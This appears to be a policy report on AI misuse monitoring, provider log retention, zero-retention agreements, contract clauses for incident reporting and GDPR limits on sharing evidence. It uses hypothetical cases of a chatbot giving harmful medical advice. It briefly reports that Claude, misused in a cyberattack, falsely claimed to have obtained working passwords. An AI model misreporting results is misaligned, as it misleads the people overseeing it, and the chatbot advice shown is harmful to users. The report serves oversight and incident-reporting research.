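The laboratories have published many of the cases their monitoring uncovered. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of accounts since February 2024. Anthropic's threat intelligence report of August 2025 described a criminal who used Claude Code, its programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used the same tool to attack about 30 organisations. It had noticed the activity in mid-September, and over the next ten days it closed the accounts and notified affected organisations.

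Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, so Anthropic had records of the sessions, which showed the attackers' targets. Patterns across accounts mattered more in a case Anthropic published in February 2026, in which it accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude as training material for their own models. Some of the account networks spread their traffic over cloud platforms as well as the direct API. In its September 2026 announcement, Anthropic reported "substantial evidence of attempted misuse" over the previous months, from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, but gave no number.

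These numbers cannot be used to estimate how often AI products hurt people, because they count only operations that the laboratories found and chose to publish. The cases also involve people who set out to do something forbidden, which neither the call centre nor the woman with the wellbeing app did.

### Why complete logs seldom show the harm

Even a complete log may not record harm, because the harm can happen after the log ends. Google's logs for Claude contain the time, the model, the request, the response and some technical data. In the emergency-call example, they would include the description of chest pain and the answer "low priority", but not whether the dispatcher accepted it, when the ambulance arrived or whether the man survived. The woman's log would stop, just as it would if she had lost interest in the app.

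Logs are sometimes wrong about what happened. In the November 2025 spying case, Claude occasionally claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, so an investigator who had only its messages would have overestimated the damage. For an AI agent (a system that carries out a series of actions with tools), the results the tools return are better evidence than the model's own account, but they also don't record what happens outside the software.

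Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. Those incidents happened in the cloud company's own systems, where automatic detection should be easiest. Harm to a patient happens outside those systems, so the share that only people can report is presumably higher. Sidhu and colleagues also compared the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers. Six explicitly described channels for reporting problems. Only Microsoft and NVIDIA explicitly offered some way to trace or monitor downstream use. Microsoft offered its customers a monitoring tool, and NVIDIA offered a watermark in its models' outputs. The model provider would not learn from either that somebody had been injured.

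A company that keeps prompts for 30 days also deletes those from the man's call almost three weeks before the call centre finishes its review, unless a classifier has flagged them. By then, only the firm's own records could show what the model received and how it answered. Anthropic advises customers on Google Cloud and Foundry to keep at least 30 days of logs, which would not have been enough. Google also lets customers save money by logging only a sample of requests, and a 10% sample would probably have missed the call.

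### How many flags would be false

Suppose a model provider did build a classifier for conversations that contribute to serious harm. Such conversations are rare, so even a very accurate classifier would raise mostly false alarms. If *p* is the share of conversations that contribute to serious harm, *s* the share of those that the classifier flags, and *f* the share of all other conversations that it flags by mistake, then

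share of flags that are correct = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

In a hypothetical example, a provider can see 100 million conversations a month, and one in a million, or 100 in total, contributes to serious harm. Its classifier flags 80 of those 100 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, or about 100,000 conversations. Only about one flag in 1,250 is correct. At five minutes per flag, reviewers would need more than 8,300 hours a month, which is full-time work for over 50 people.

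| Classifier | Correct flags | False flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flags 0.1% | 80 | about 100,000 | 0.08% |
| Wrongly flags 0.01% | 80 | about 10,000 | 0.8% |
| Wrongly flags 0.1%, followed by a second classifier that keeps 90% of correct flags and 1% of false ones | 72 | about 1,000 | 6.7% |

The second classifier greatly reduces the review work, to about 90 hours a month. This estimate assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes. In practice, both might misread the same things, such as a novelist's questions about poison, which would make the reduction smaller. For half its flags to be correct, a single classifier could wrongly flag only one harmless conversation in 1.25 million.

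The five-minute estimate is also optimistic. A reviewer can often recognise a threat or a plan for a cyberattack as a violation by reading it, but can't tell from the text whether a woman who wrote that she had stopped her medicine later fell ill. To find out, the model provider would have to ask the software firm, which may not know either. A flag with a 0.08% chance of being correct is also far below the "reasonable likelihood" at which the Code of Practice requires a report.

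## Zero data retention and enterprise privacy promises

A reviewer needs to read the conversation to check a flag, but many business customers have zero data retention agreements. Under these agreements, the model provider stores neither the request nor the answer, with some exceptions. If a doctor suspects weeks later that a chatbot's advice made a patient ill, the provider has no record of what the model wrote.

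### What disappears and what remains

The server has to hold a prompt in memory while the model processes it. Anthropic's *API and data retention* promises only that Anthropic will not store prompts or responses "at rest", meaning on disk or in similar storage, after returning the response.

Some data derived from the prompt can last slightly longer. Providers save the model's intermediate calculations so that it does not have to repeat them when a later request begins with the same text. Anthropic holds this cache in memory. OpenAI may keep it in encrypted form for up to 24 hours on the machines that run the model. Google also saves it to disk for up to 24 hours by default for some models, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. Customers whose rules forbid any storage therefore have to switch this caching off.

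Other records survive for much longer:

- Billing and usage records. Zero retention covers the text of prompts and answers, not what OpenAI calls "system data", such as account details, usage statistics, bills and support requests.
- Classifier results. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers so that it can enforce its usage policy.
- Flagged conversations. Anthropic may keep flagged text for up to two years even when the customer has zero retention. OpenAI's standing exception is much narrower and covers images that may show child sexual abuse, which it must report by law.
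- Anything else that the law requires the provider to keep.

If a classifier flags the wellbeing chatbot's advice about medicine, Anthropic may still have the conversation a year later, while OpenAI normally would not.

A provider can promise not to train on customers' data and still store it. OpenAI has not trained its models on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opts in, but by default it stores prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to monitor abuse. Under zero data retention, it excludes the customer's text from its abuse-monitoring logs.

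Companies also use the term "zero data retention" loosely. Google logs prompts and responses for one version of Gemini 4 for up to 30 days. It says that for some customers these logs still meet zero-retention standards, because the logs stay in the customer's own cloud environment and Google's staff do not review them. An investigator would therefore have to ask what "zero retention" covers for a particular customer.

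### Who can get it

Customers who use a model provider's API directly usually have to request zero retention and get the provider's approval. On the cloud platforms it is often the default, so the software firm in the example may have it without asking.

| Service | Text kept by default | How a business gets zero retention |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's direct API | Prompts and outputs for 30 days under the standard setting | By agreement with Anthropic; special arrangements for Fable and Mythos models |
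| OpenAI's direct API | Prompts and outputs for up to 30 days | With OpenAI's approval |
| Amazon Bedrock | None for models such as Claude Opus 4.8; flagged traffic for OpenAI's closed models; all traffic for Claude Fable | Often automatic; otherwise AWS decides case by case with the model provider |
| Google Cloud | None for most other companies' models; flagged prompts for most of Google's own; all traffic for "Advanced AI" models | By switching off certain features; for Advanced AI, with the model provider's approval |
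| Microsoft Foundry, models hosted by Microsoft | Microsoft may store text to check for abuse | Managed customers can apply to change the monitoring |

Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about data retention for its less capable models. It calls 30-day retention "standard" but also states that conversation content "is not retained by default" except for the most capable models.

Zero retention does not cover features that need storage. Anthropic's batch service, which processes many requests together, keeps jobs for 29 days, and uploaded files stay until the customer deletes them or they expire. Anthropic's API usually accepts these requests even from customers with zero-retention agreements, so a developer can use features the agreement doesn't cover without noticing. OpenAI keeps conversations saved through its conversations feature until the developer deletes them. If the wellbeing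 app used that feature, OpenAI could still have the transcripts despite the zero-retention agreement.

European customers have another reason to choose these arrangements. OpenAI lets a customer keep its data in Europe only if it has zero retention or one of three related controls, all of which restrict what OpenAI's staff can read. A company that stores its data in Europe for legal reasons therefore also makes its conversations less visible to OpenAI.

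### Whether the most capable models require retention

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic made 30-day data retention a condition of access to its most capable models. Its *Covered Models* lists versions 5 to 5.2 of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, and the rule applies on every platform that offers them. AWS blocks requests to Claude Fable from customers whose accounts are set to zero retention.

Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported in September that Anthropic was backing away from the requirement after many businesses objected. The headline overstates the change, because 30-day retention is still the default. Anthropic offered Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with customer-held logs, as an alternative, and gave eligible customers zero retention in the meantime. On Bedrock, AWS grants this temporary exemption until 31 December 2026. Anthropic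 limits it mainly to customers' "own internal business applications", which seems to exclude a public app such as the wellbeing chatbot.

In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026), OpenAI committed to keep offering zero retention for its most capable models and announced a new monitoring system to make that possible. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presented OpenAI and Anthropic as rivals on this point. But OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models. It may then store flagged conversations and have staff read them if it needs to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity".

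How much data is retained depends as much on which cloud company sells the model as on the model itself. Google Cloud logs all prompts and responses for OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna models for up to 30 days, unless the customer gets an exemption, which the model provider must approve. AWS keeps only flagged traffic for OpenAI's closed models. Two firms could therefore build the same app on the same model through different sellers and leave very different evidence.

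### The wellbeing chatbot after 40 days

Suppose the conversation in which the woman decides to stop her medicine takes place on 1 March 2029, and her doctor connects her illness with the app on 10 April, 40 days later. If the terms of late 2026 still apply, this is what remains:

| Arrangement | Text of the conversation | What anyone could establish |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day retention, not flagged | Deleted on 31 March | That the firm's account used the model |
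| 30-day retention, flagged | Perhaps still with Anthropic, if Anthropic held the data; deleted if AWS held it | With the text, what she wrote and what the model answered |
| Zero retention, not flagged | Never stored | That the firm's account used the model |
| Firm keeps its own logs for a year | Complete, at the firm | The conversation, the user and, if recorded, the instructions and model version |

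Standard retention is hardly better than zero retention for harm discovered this late, but the difference matters in the first 30 days. If the doctor had made the connection in the first week, a model provider with the logs could have read the conversation and searched for other people who had received similar advice. With zero retention, it could have done neither, although it could still have tested whether the model now gives such advice.

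The firm's own logs are the best evidence, whatever its arrangement with the model provider. But the AI Act does not require the firm to keep them. Article 19 requires providers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, and the app is not high-risk. Data protection law also limits how long the firm may keep such intimate conversations. Even if the firm has complete logs, it may not want to share them.

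### The case for and against

The simplest argument for zero retention is that nobody can steal, leak or demand in court a conversation that no longer exists. Companies send models financial records, health data and unpublished business plans, and every extra copy adds risk.

Some customers also have little choice but to require zero retention. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers and learned that a company may have to notify all its own customers and rewrite contracts if it lets another supplier store its data. Strict rules can also govern who may read legal advice or drug-safety reports. Microsoft acknowledges that some customers "don't have the right" to let it store and review their prompts. In the United States, OpenAI (2026) required zero retention or a similar control for any use of its API with protected health information, though it has since added other options. Some companies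 enforce zero retention centrally. InfoQ described a technical rule that blocks every other retention setting across a company's AWS accounts, except for approved uses.

If model providers insisted on keeping all customer data, some of these customers would presumably stop using their models or run an open-weight model on their own computers, where its developer cannot see how it is used.

The argument against zero retention is that it removes evidence, often where mistakes do the most damage. The industries that most want it include health care and finance, where a wrong answer can harm somebody's health or wipe out their savings. Microsoft warns that abuse detection may be less accurate when nobody reviews stored prompts. A model provider without logs also cannot examine earlier outputs once it discovers a fault, and it is less likely to learn of an incident it would have to report.

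The privacy case for zero retention seems stronger where the customer keeps good records, since the evidence still exists and fewer people can read it. It is much weaker where the customer also deletes its logs. OpenAI makes zero-retention customers responsible for their users' compliance with its policies and for any reporting the law requires of them, but this does not require them to keep transcripts or tell OpenAI about an injury.

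### Compromises between privacy and detection

The least intrusive compromise is to screen conversations while the model is answering and store no text. Providers already do this under zero retention. A stored classifier result could later show that the system flagged something on a certain date, but not what the model wrote. The classifier can also check earlier conversations only if the app sends them again. Otherwise, each of the woman's nightly chats over the month might look harmless on its own.

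Keeping only flagged conversations preserves the text of some of the most worrying ones without retaining most customers' data. AWS does this for OpenAI's closed models, and Anthropic's version of zero retention has much the same effect. The retention period matters a great deal. AWS would have deleted a flagged conversation by day 40, whereas Anthropic might keep it for two years. The main weakness is that any conversation the classifiers miss is lost.

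Anthropic's and OpenAI's new systems allow monitoring over a longer period without giving either company's staff access to the text. Anthropic's system sends its warnings to the customer, who therefore has to provide the staff to deal with them, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, sends the full alert to the customer and only the category and severity of the problem to OpenAI. The customer can choose to share more with OpenAI.

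OpenAI's design has a small advantage for incident reporting, because OpenAI at least learns that something happened and can ask about it. Anthropic may learn nothing unless the customer contacts it. Neither system would necessarily react to bad medical advice, because both mainly look for misuse and agents that exceed their instructions.

Encrypted escrow would go further. A custodian would store conversations it could not read, and a key would decrypt them only under conditions agreed in advance. OpenAI has announced part of this, an option to store conversations on its own servers with encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated monitoring still has to read the text somewhere. OpenAI engineer Sai Deep Tetali argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that confidential computing can help. It processes data in a sealed-off part of the hardware that even the machine's operator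 cannot inspect, and remote attestation lets outsiders verify which software is running there. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges.

Customer-held keys protect privacy well, but a customer that fears a lawsuit could block an investigation by refusing to unlock the conversation or by destroying the key. An escrow for serious incidents would need an independent key-holder and a clear trigger, such as a report from a hospital, and it would have to keep conversations for well over 30 days. It would contain months of private conversations, almost all from people who were never harmed, and data protection law might not allow that.

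## Contract clauses that require customers to report incidents

The software firm often holds the only complete record of a conversation, so the model provider's best chance of learning about an injury is a report from the firm. A contract could require such reports even where the AI Act does not. The standard business terms of several large AI and cloud companies already require customers to report stolen passwords and cyberattacks, but not injuries to users.

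### What current terms require

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require customers to "promptly notify" Anthropic if they believe that someone has compromised their account, or that an attack on it may affect the service. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement requires prompt notice of "unauthorized access to the Account or the Services", and OpenAI (2026) kept that wording in a version for US government agencies. Neither duty covers wrong medical advice or a death. Google Cloud's general terms require notice of unauthorised access to "Software", defined as programs that customers run on their own systems. The definition excludes cloud services, so the duty does not cover models used through the cloud.

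OpenAI revised two other documents, its *Usage policies* (2026) and *Service terms* (2026), in November 2026, three months after the AI Office began enforcement. Neither revision added a duty to report harm. The *Usage policies* mention "a simple way to report misuse", and the *Service terms* let users report customised versions of ChatGPT that break the rules, but both kinds of reporting are voluntary. The most detailed advice on reporting is in OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers on child sexual abuse material. It recommends keeping usable records and deciding in advance who handles reports, but the reports go to the authorities or a hotline, not to OpenAI.

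Customers have a strong reason to tell their model provider about copyright claims. Anthropic and OpenAI both promise to defend customers against certain intellectual property claims and expect prompt notice in return, so a customer sued over copied text will contact its provider quickly. Customers gain no such protection by reporting a lawsuit over a patient's death.

Model providers can also ask customers for information. Anthropic's customers must cooperate with "reasonable requests for information" that support compliance with its usage policy, including requests to verify how they use the service. Anthropic could probably use this clause to ask what a wellbeing app does. It is less clear whether the clause covers questions about an accident in which nobody broke the policy, and Anthropic has to know about the accident before it can ask.

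Two other details make it harder to tell which model a product uses. OpenAI required developers to register their applications until November 2022, when it dropped the requirement and relied on monitoring for violations instead. The 2025 services agreement forbids either party from making public statements about their relationship without the other's written permission. A firm that wanted to warn the public about a fault in OpenAI's model might therefore first need OpenAI's permission to say that it is a customer.

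### Whether the duties pass through a reseller

A customer can have a contract with the model provider without having an account there. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Claude models on Bedrock are "sold by Anthropic", and customers accept Anthropic's terms, which include a duty to report a compromised account. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded that customers of Claude Platform on AWS must also accept Anthropic's commercial terms. If the firm in the example uses Claude through AWS, Anthropic could therefore require it to report incidents directly to Anthropic. By contrast, AWS itself sells Alibaba's Qwen models.

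Some businesses buy Google's cloud services through a reseller. Google Cloud leaves the customer and the reseller to define their duties towards each other. The reseller usually provides technical support too, so a customer that asks about a strange answer from a model may never deal with Google or the model's developer.

Anthropic requires customers to warn their own users that the model's factual claims may be false, but it does not require customers to collect reports from users who were harmed after relying on a false claim.

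### Wording that providers could borrow

Punzi and colleagues found no published model terms for Article 25(4) agreements. Any terms that the AI Office publishes will be meant for high-risk systems, not for products like the wellbeing chatbot.

The companies' other contracts already include duties to notify, keep evidence and answer questions, which are much of what a reporting clause needs. In its data processing addendum, as quoted by ConductAtlas, OpenAI promises to notify customers "without undue delay" of security incidents that affect their personal data. Its *Professional Services Security Measures* require subcontractors that want to move customer data to keep evidence of the customer's approval and show it to OpenAI on request. Google Cloud can require a customer to provide, within 30 days, a written report on how it has used Google Cloud's software.

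### An illustrative clause

The following draft is hypothetical. "Provider" means the model provider and "Customer" means any business that builds a product on the model.

1. **Trigger.** The Customer must notify the Provider when it has reason to suspect that the model's output contributed to a serious incident, as Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines it. The Customer need not establish the cause first.
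2. **Deadline.** The first notice is due within three days of the suspicion. The Customer must add further information as it learns more.
3. **Contents.** The notice must give the product, the model and version, the date, the country, the harm and the suspected role of the output, as far as the Customer knows them. It must not name the affected person.
4. **Evidence.** Both parties must keep the relevant prompts, outputs, instructions and tool results for 12 months, as far as data protection law allows.
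5. **Contact.** The Provider must staff an address for notices and confirm receipt within one working day.
6. **Confidentiality.** The Provider may use the notice only to investigate, correct the model, warn other customers without identifying this one, and report to authorities.
7. **Protection.** A notice is not an admission of fault. The Provider must not suspend the Customer or claim money from it because of what an honest notice reveals, unless the Customer broke the rules deliberately. It may restrict a product to prevent further serious harm.
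8. **Pass-down.** The Customer must place the same duty on businesses that use or resell its product, and give private users a simple way to report harm. Any of them may notify the Provider directly.
9. **Audit.** Once a year, and after any incident, the Provider may ask the Customer how it collects complaints and which incidents it has recorded.

The most important part of the clause is what triggers the duty to report. If the clause required proof that the model caused the harm, a firm could investigate for months before it had to report anything. With a very low threshold, the provider would receive a notice whenever an unhappy user blamed the software. "Reason to suspect" falls between these thresholds and is close to the Code of Practice's "reasonable likelihood".

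The draft leaves out near misses to keep the reporting burden small, so odd failures in fifty products would go unreported if none seriously hurt anyone. A provider could ask larger customers for a short quarterly summary of such failures, which would be far less work than fifty separate notices.

Paragraph 8 allows direct notice because deadlines add up along a chain. If the call centre, the firm and the reseller each have three days to tell the next company, the news can take nine days to reach the model provider. Pass-down duties already exist in this market, for example in Google's terms for resellers of "Advanced AI" models.

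The confidentiality paragraph has to change the usual rules. Anthropic treats prompts and outputs as the customer's confidential information. It may disclose them when the law requires, but it must normally tell the customer promptly and cooperate with the customer's efforts to narrow the disclosure. A customer can also ask Anthropic to destroy its confidential information, although Anthropic may keep what it needs to comply with the law. Under these rules, a customer could report an incident and then try to limit what the AI Office sees.

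### The clause applied to the wellbeing chatbot

Suppose the woman fills in the app's report form on 12 April 2029, two days after her doctor connects her illness with the app. The firm reads the conversation, sees that the chatbot encouraged her, and must notify the model provider by 15 April. The provider then has 15 days under the Code to report to the AI Office, so its deadline is 30 April.

The clause does much less to preserve evidence. The duty to keep logs begins only when somebody suspects harm, and by 12 April a provider with 30-day retention has already deleted the conversation. A stronger clause would require every customer to keep logs for a few months in case something goes wrong, but this would raise the same privacy objection as an escrow.

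The report form matters as much as the duty to notify, because the clause requires the firm to notify the model provider only if the firm suspects an incident. If the woman never uses the form and her doctor never contacts the firm, the firm suspects nothing and owes no notice.

Such a clause would do more for the emergency-call assistant, because the call centre investigates deaths anyway. The firm would have to write to the model provider by 23 April instead of 2 June, which would bring the deadline for the report to the AI Office forward by 40 days, to 3 May. The call centre's own three-day reporting period might have begun in March, when its reviewers first doubted the software's suggestion.

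### Why customers stay silent

Liability is probably the strongest reason. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI's customers must defend OpenAI against third-party claims related to their applications and pay the resulting damages. If the woman learns whose model the app uses and sues OpenAI as well, the firm may have to pay for both defences. Anthropic's version is narrower and covers claims related to the data that customers and their users submit, or to uses that break Anthropic's rules.

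The firm also has little to gain financially by blaming the model. Both companies generally limit their liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months and exclude most indirect losses. A firm that pays €2,000 a month could normally recover at most €24,000, even if the accident cost it far more.

A firm that reports an incident can also lose its access to the model. OpenAI prohibits tools that give tailored advice requiring a licence, such as medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. It also prohibits automating high-stakes medical decisions without human review. Describing what happened to the woman would almost certainly raise the question of whether the firm's app breaks the first rule. Anthropic may suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that the customer or one of its users has broken the rules, and it accepts no liability for the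 consequences. A suspension might therefore shut down both of the firm's products, even if the complaint was about only one.

Reporting could also expose trade secrets, because a useful notice may have to include the firm's instructions to the model. These instructions can be a large part of what distinguishes one app from another, and the model provider may be a competitor. OpenAI, for example, offers ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT for Financial Services. Paragraph 6 of the draft forbids using a notice to develop products, but a small firm would find it very hard to prove a breach.

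Finally, the firm may fear for its reputation. Once the model provider knows about an incident, it may have to tell the AI Office, and the firm loses control over who else finds out. But a firm that believes the model was at fault may be eager to report, both to get the fault corrected and to show that it acted responsibly. Firms are least likely to report when they suspect that their own instructions caused the incident or know that they ignored a rule.

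### Why model providers may not ask

Every notice under such a clause could start one of the Code's reporting deadlines, and a claimant might later demand the notice in court. A provider with tens of thousands of business customers would need staff to sort the notices, and some customers might move to a competitor whose terms require less reporting.

Providers can't convincingly blame a lack of bargaining power for the absence of a reporting clause, at least with customers on standard terms. Anthropic can change its terms with 30 days' notice, and changes that respond to a new law or regulation take effect immediately, so it could have added a clause at any time since the duty to report serious incidents began. OpenAI tightened its rules against training rival models on its outputs when it updated its usage policies in November 2026.

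Both companies' terms make the customer responsible for checking outputs, and lawyers who start from that position may not think to ask for incident reports. The omission therefore does not prove that either company prefers not to know. The AI Act also gives providers a reason to ask, because a company that must track serious incidents can cite a reporting clause, and the notices it has received, as evidence that it has a working process.

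### Whether the proposed remedies would work

A rough calculation helps to compare the remedies. Suppose that reporting an incident costs the firm *R*, that the model provider has a probability *q* of discovering an unreported one, and that the firm loses *L* if it does. A firm that cares only about money reports when

*R* < *qL*.

A firm might face €60,000 in legal fees and lost business if it reports an incident. If it stays silent, it might have a 5% chance of being discovered and losing access to the model, which would cost it €400,000. The expected loss from staying silent is then only €20,000, so a firm that considers only money would not report. It would report if a safe harbour cut the cost of reporting to €15,000, or if audits raised the chance of discovery to 20%, and so the expected loss to €80,000. Real firms also care about their users, so some would report anyway.

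**Safe harbours** reduce *R*. Paragraph 7 of the draft covers suspension and claims by the model provider, but a contract binds only those who sign it, so the woman could still sue and an authority could still impose a fine. Only legislation could change that, and it would raise a conflict between learning from incidents and holding companies accountable. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews incident reporting in nine US industries and explains that systems rarely serve both aims well, because the prospect of a fine deters voluntary reporting. It suggests a separate system for each aim. Contractual notices could serve learning while the Act's mandatory reports serve accountability, but the separation would be incomplete because the model provider has to pass serious incidents on to the AI Office.

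Shared-incident bodies would collect reports from many firms, remove the firms' names and tell each model provider about patterns in its model. This is the most promising way to recognise a single flaw behind many odd failures, and it would ease firms' fear of losing access to the model if they report. Wei and Heim describe a comparable US database on dam safety, which combines material from federal programmes, engineers and professional organisations. They find that existing AI incident databases lack such support from industry and government. A shared body would also need new contract wording, because Anthropic's confidentiality rules would not normally let it pass on a customer's prompts without the customer's agreement. If the body removed too much detail from the reports, the model provider could not reproduce the fault.

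**Making access conditional on reporting** raises *L*. OpenAI already requires companies to get its approval before giving others direct access to its models. It could approve only those that promise to forward incident reports, which would cover many downstream firms through a few agreements. The approval rule does not cover ordinary applications, so it would affect the firm in the example only through its reseller. The main weakness is that threatening to cut off access does little when failures to report are hard to detect. The threat could even reduce reporting, because a firm that has missed the deadline by a week might decide never to report. Customers may also resist, as they did when Anthropic made data retention a condition of access.

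A safe harbour for customers who report incidents, combined with modest audits, seems the best place to start. The safe harbour would make reporting less risky for customers, and the audits would make unreported incidents more likely to be found. Template contract terms from the AI Office would help even though they are voluntary. If all the large providers adopted the same clause, none of them would lose customers by going first.

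### Small customers who click to accept

A two-person company accepts its model provider's standard terms without negotiating. OpenAI's agreement can take effect when a customer clicks "I agree" or uses the service, and Anthropic's when a customer first gains access. A provider could therefore introduce a reporting clause easily, because one change to its standard terms would bind thousands of businesses. But few of them would read it, and a developer who didn't know about the clause would not know to report an incident that put a user in hospital.

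A reporting button in the developer's account would probably get more small customers to report incidents than careful legal wording would. The button could open a form that fills in the account and the available model versions automatically and includes a few plain questions about what happened. The provider could also remind customers about the button when announcing a new model. Auditing every small customer would be disproportionate, so the provider could check a random sample.

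A large customer, such as a bank or hospital group, can negotiate its own agreement and may insist on removing the reporting clause, although its products could affect far more people than a small developer's app. A provider that wants to hear about the worst incidents would have to refuse to remove the clause, or at least keep the duty to report deaths and serious injuries in every contract.

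## Data protection limits on sharing incident evidence

A contract can require the software firm to tell the model provider about an injury, but the best evidence is often a private conversation about someone's health. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, limits who may share such a conversation and for what purposes. Personal data is any information about an identified or identifiable living person.

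Suppose the woman in the example got the wellbeing chatbot from a clinic that offers it to its patients, which makes the clinic the deployer. We still assume the app is not high-risk, so the AI Act does not require the clinic or the firm to report her illness. Her chat transcript covers a month of nightly conversations about her sleep, her diagnosis and the medicine she stopped taking. The clinic wants the firm to explain the chatbot's advice, the firm wants to ask the model provider, and the model provider may have to report to the AI Office.

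### Who decides what happens to the transcript

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. While the woman is chatting, the clinic is the controller, because it chose to offer her the app, and the firm is its processor. The reseller and the model provider are further processors if they handle the text, and the firm needs the clinic's authorisation to use them. If the woman had downloaded the app herself, the firm would be the controller.

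Under Article 28, a processor may use the data only on the controller's documented instructions, unless EU or national law requires otherwise. The firm therefore needs the clinic's agreement before it sends the transcript to the model provider. If it sends the transcript for its own reasons, for example to show that the model was at fault, it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis.

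A model provider that still has the conversation in its logs faces the same restriction, because it received the text to generate an answer, not to study an accident. The provider's duty to report serious incidents may count as a legal requirement that overrides the controller's instructions, in which case the provider must normally inform the controller before using the text.

| Step | Roles | Purpose | Most likely legal basis | Exemption for health data |
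|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic to firm | The clinic is the controller, the firm its processor | To find out why the chatbot gave a patient bad advice | The clinic's basis for treating her | Provision and management of health care |
| Firm to model provider | The clinic or the firm is the controller, depending on who decides to share; the model provider becomes a separate controller | To correct the model and decide whether to report | Legitimate interests | Explicit consent |
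| Model provider to AI Office | Separate controllers | To report a serious incident and supervise the model | Legal obligation for the model provider; public task for the AI Office | Substantial public interest, which is open to argument |

The AI Office is part of an EU institution, so it follows Regulation (EU) 2018/1725, a separate data protection law with very similar rules.

### Whether a voluntary report has a legal basis

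Sharing personal data is hardest to justify when the firm passes it to the model provider, because no law requires the firm to do so. A legal obligation is one of the six legal bases for using personal data under Article 6 of the GDPR, but it has to come from EU or national law and bind the controller itself. A reporting clause in a contract does not qualify. Neither does the model provider's duty under Article 55 of the AI Act, because that duty does not bind the firm.

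The model provider has a better case for relying on Article 55 once it receives the transcript. The article does not specify what personal data a provider may use, but the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together data protection authorities, has accepted a similarly general duty as a legal basis. Under its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), an online platform can rely on its Digital Services Act duty to protect children if it shows that its use of data is necessary and proportionate, but the duty alone does not justify storing users' ages permanently. By the same reasoning, Article 55 could justify reading the woman's last conversations but not keeping the whole transcript indefinitely.

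The firm's best option is "legitimate interests". The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) set out three conditions for using this basis, all of which the firm must meet:

- **A legitimate interest.** The interest can belong to the controller or to somebody else. The firm wants a safe product, the model provider wants to correct its model, and other users want to avoid the same harm.
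- **Necessity.** The firm must need the personal data for that purpose. It can probably justify sending the exchange about the medicine, but not a month of conversations about the woman's marriage and her job.
- **Balance.** The woman's interests and rights must not outweigh the reasons for sharing. Removing her name, limiting access and deleting the copy after the investigation all help.

Using legitimate interests in this way has some official support. The EDPB (2026) reports that consultation respondents welcomed its confirmation that this basis may cover platforms' voluntary searches for illegal content. The comparison is imperfect because a platform that searches its own service does not have to send anything to another company. A public hospital would also need a different basis, since public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests for their official tasks.

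The new use must also be compatible with the purpose for which the clinic or the firm collected the data. Relevant factors include the link between the two purposes, what the woman would expect, how sensitive the data is, the consequences for her and any safeguards. She would probably expect the clinic to investigate why its chatbot gave her bad advice, but she might not expect an AI company on another continent to read about her diagnosis. Sharing a short, pseudonymised extract would probably pass this test, but sharing the full transcript might well fail.

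### Health data, criminal offences and transfers

Even if the firm has a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR, Article 9 prohibits the use of health data unless one of its exemptions applies, and legitimate interests is not one of them. The clinic can use the exemption for providing and managing health care when it asks the firm for an explanation, as long as someone bound by professional secrecy is responsible for the data. That exemption is unlikely to cover a model provider that uses the transcript for its own purposes.

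The clearest solution is to ask the woman for her explicit consent, which Article 9 accepts as a basis for using health data. She has good reason to agree if she wants to prevent the same thing happening to others. The app's report form could ask separately whether the firm may share the conversation with the model provider and the AI Office. But she might refuse, or withdraw her consent later, and the firm could not require her consent as a condition of using the app.

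The other exemptions are narrower. If the person the health data describes is unconscious and other people are in danger, the firm may be able to share the data to protect those people's vital interests. It may also use health data to bring or defend a legal claim, but this exemption suits a lawsuit better than an early warning. The exemptions for substantial public interest and public health both need a basis in EU or national law, which a voluntary report does not have.

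In the other example, the man's death removes some of these obstacles, because the GDPR does not cover the personal data of dead people. But the recording of his emergency call contains the dispatcher's personal data, and national rules on medical confidentiality may still apply.

Article 10 also restricts the use of data about criminal convictions and offences. A private company may use such data only if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, and consent alone is not enough. If the woman mentioned that she bought pills illegally or that her partner hit her, the firm should normally remove those passages, even if she has agreed to share everything else. The restriction is a bigger problem in cases of deliberate misuse, because the incident is itself the suspected offence.

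A transfer outside the European Economic Area needs a further justification. If the model provider is American and has joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, the firm may be able to use the European Commission's 2023 decision on the framework, provided that it is still in force in 2029. Otherwise, the companies can sign the Commission's standard contractual clauses. These differ for controllers and processors, so clauses that cover the model provider as a processor do not automatically cover its own investigation. If the firm deals with the model provider's European subsidiary, the same issue arises when the subsidiary sends the transcript to colleagues in the United States.

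### What pseudonymisation achieves after EDPS v SRB

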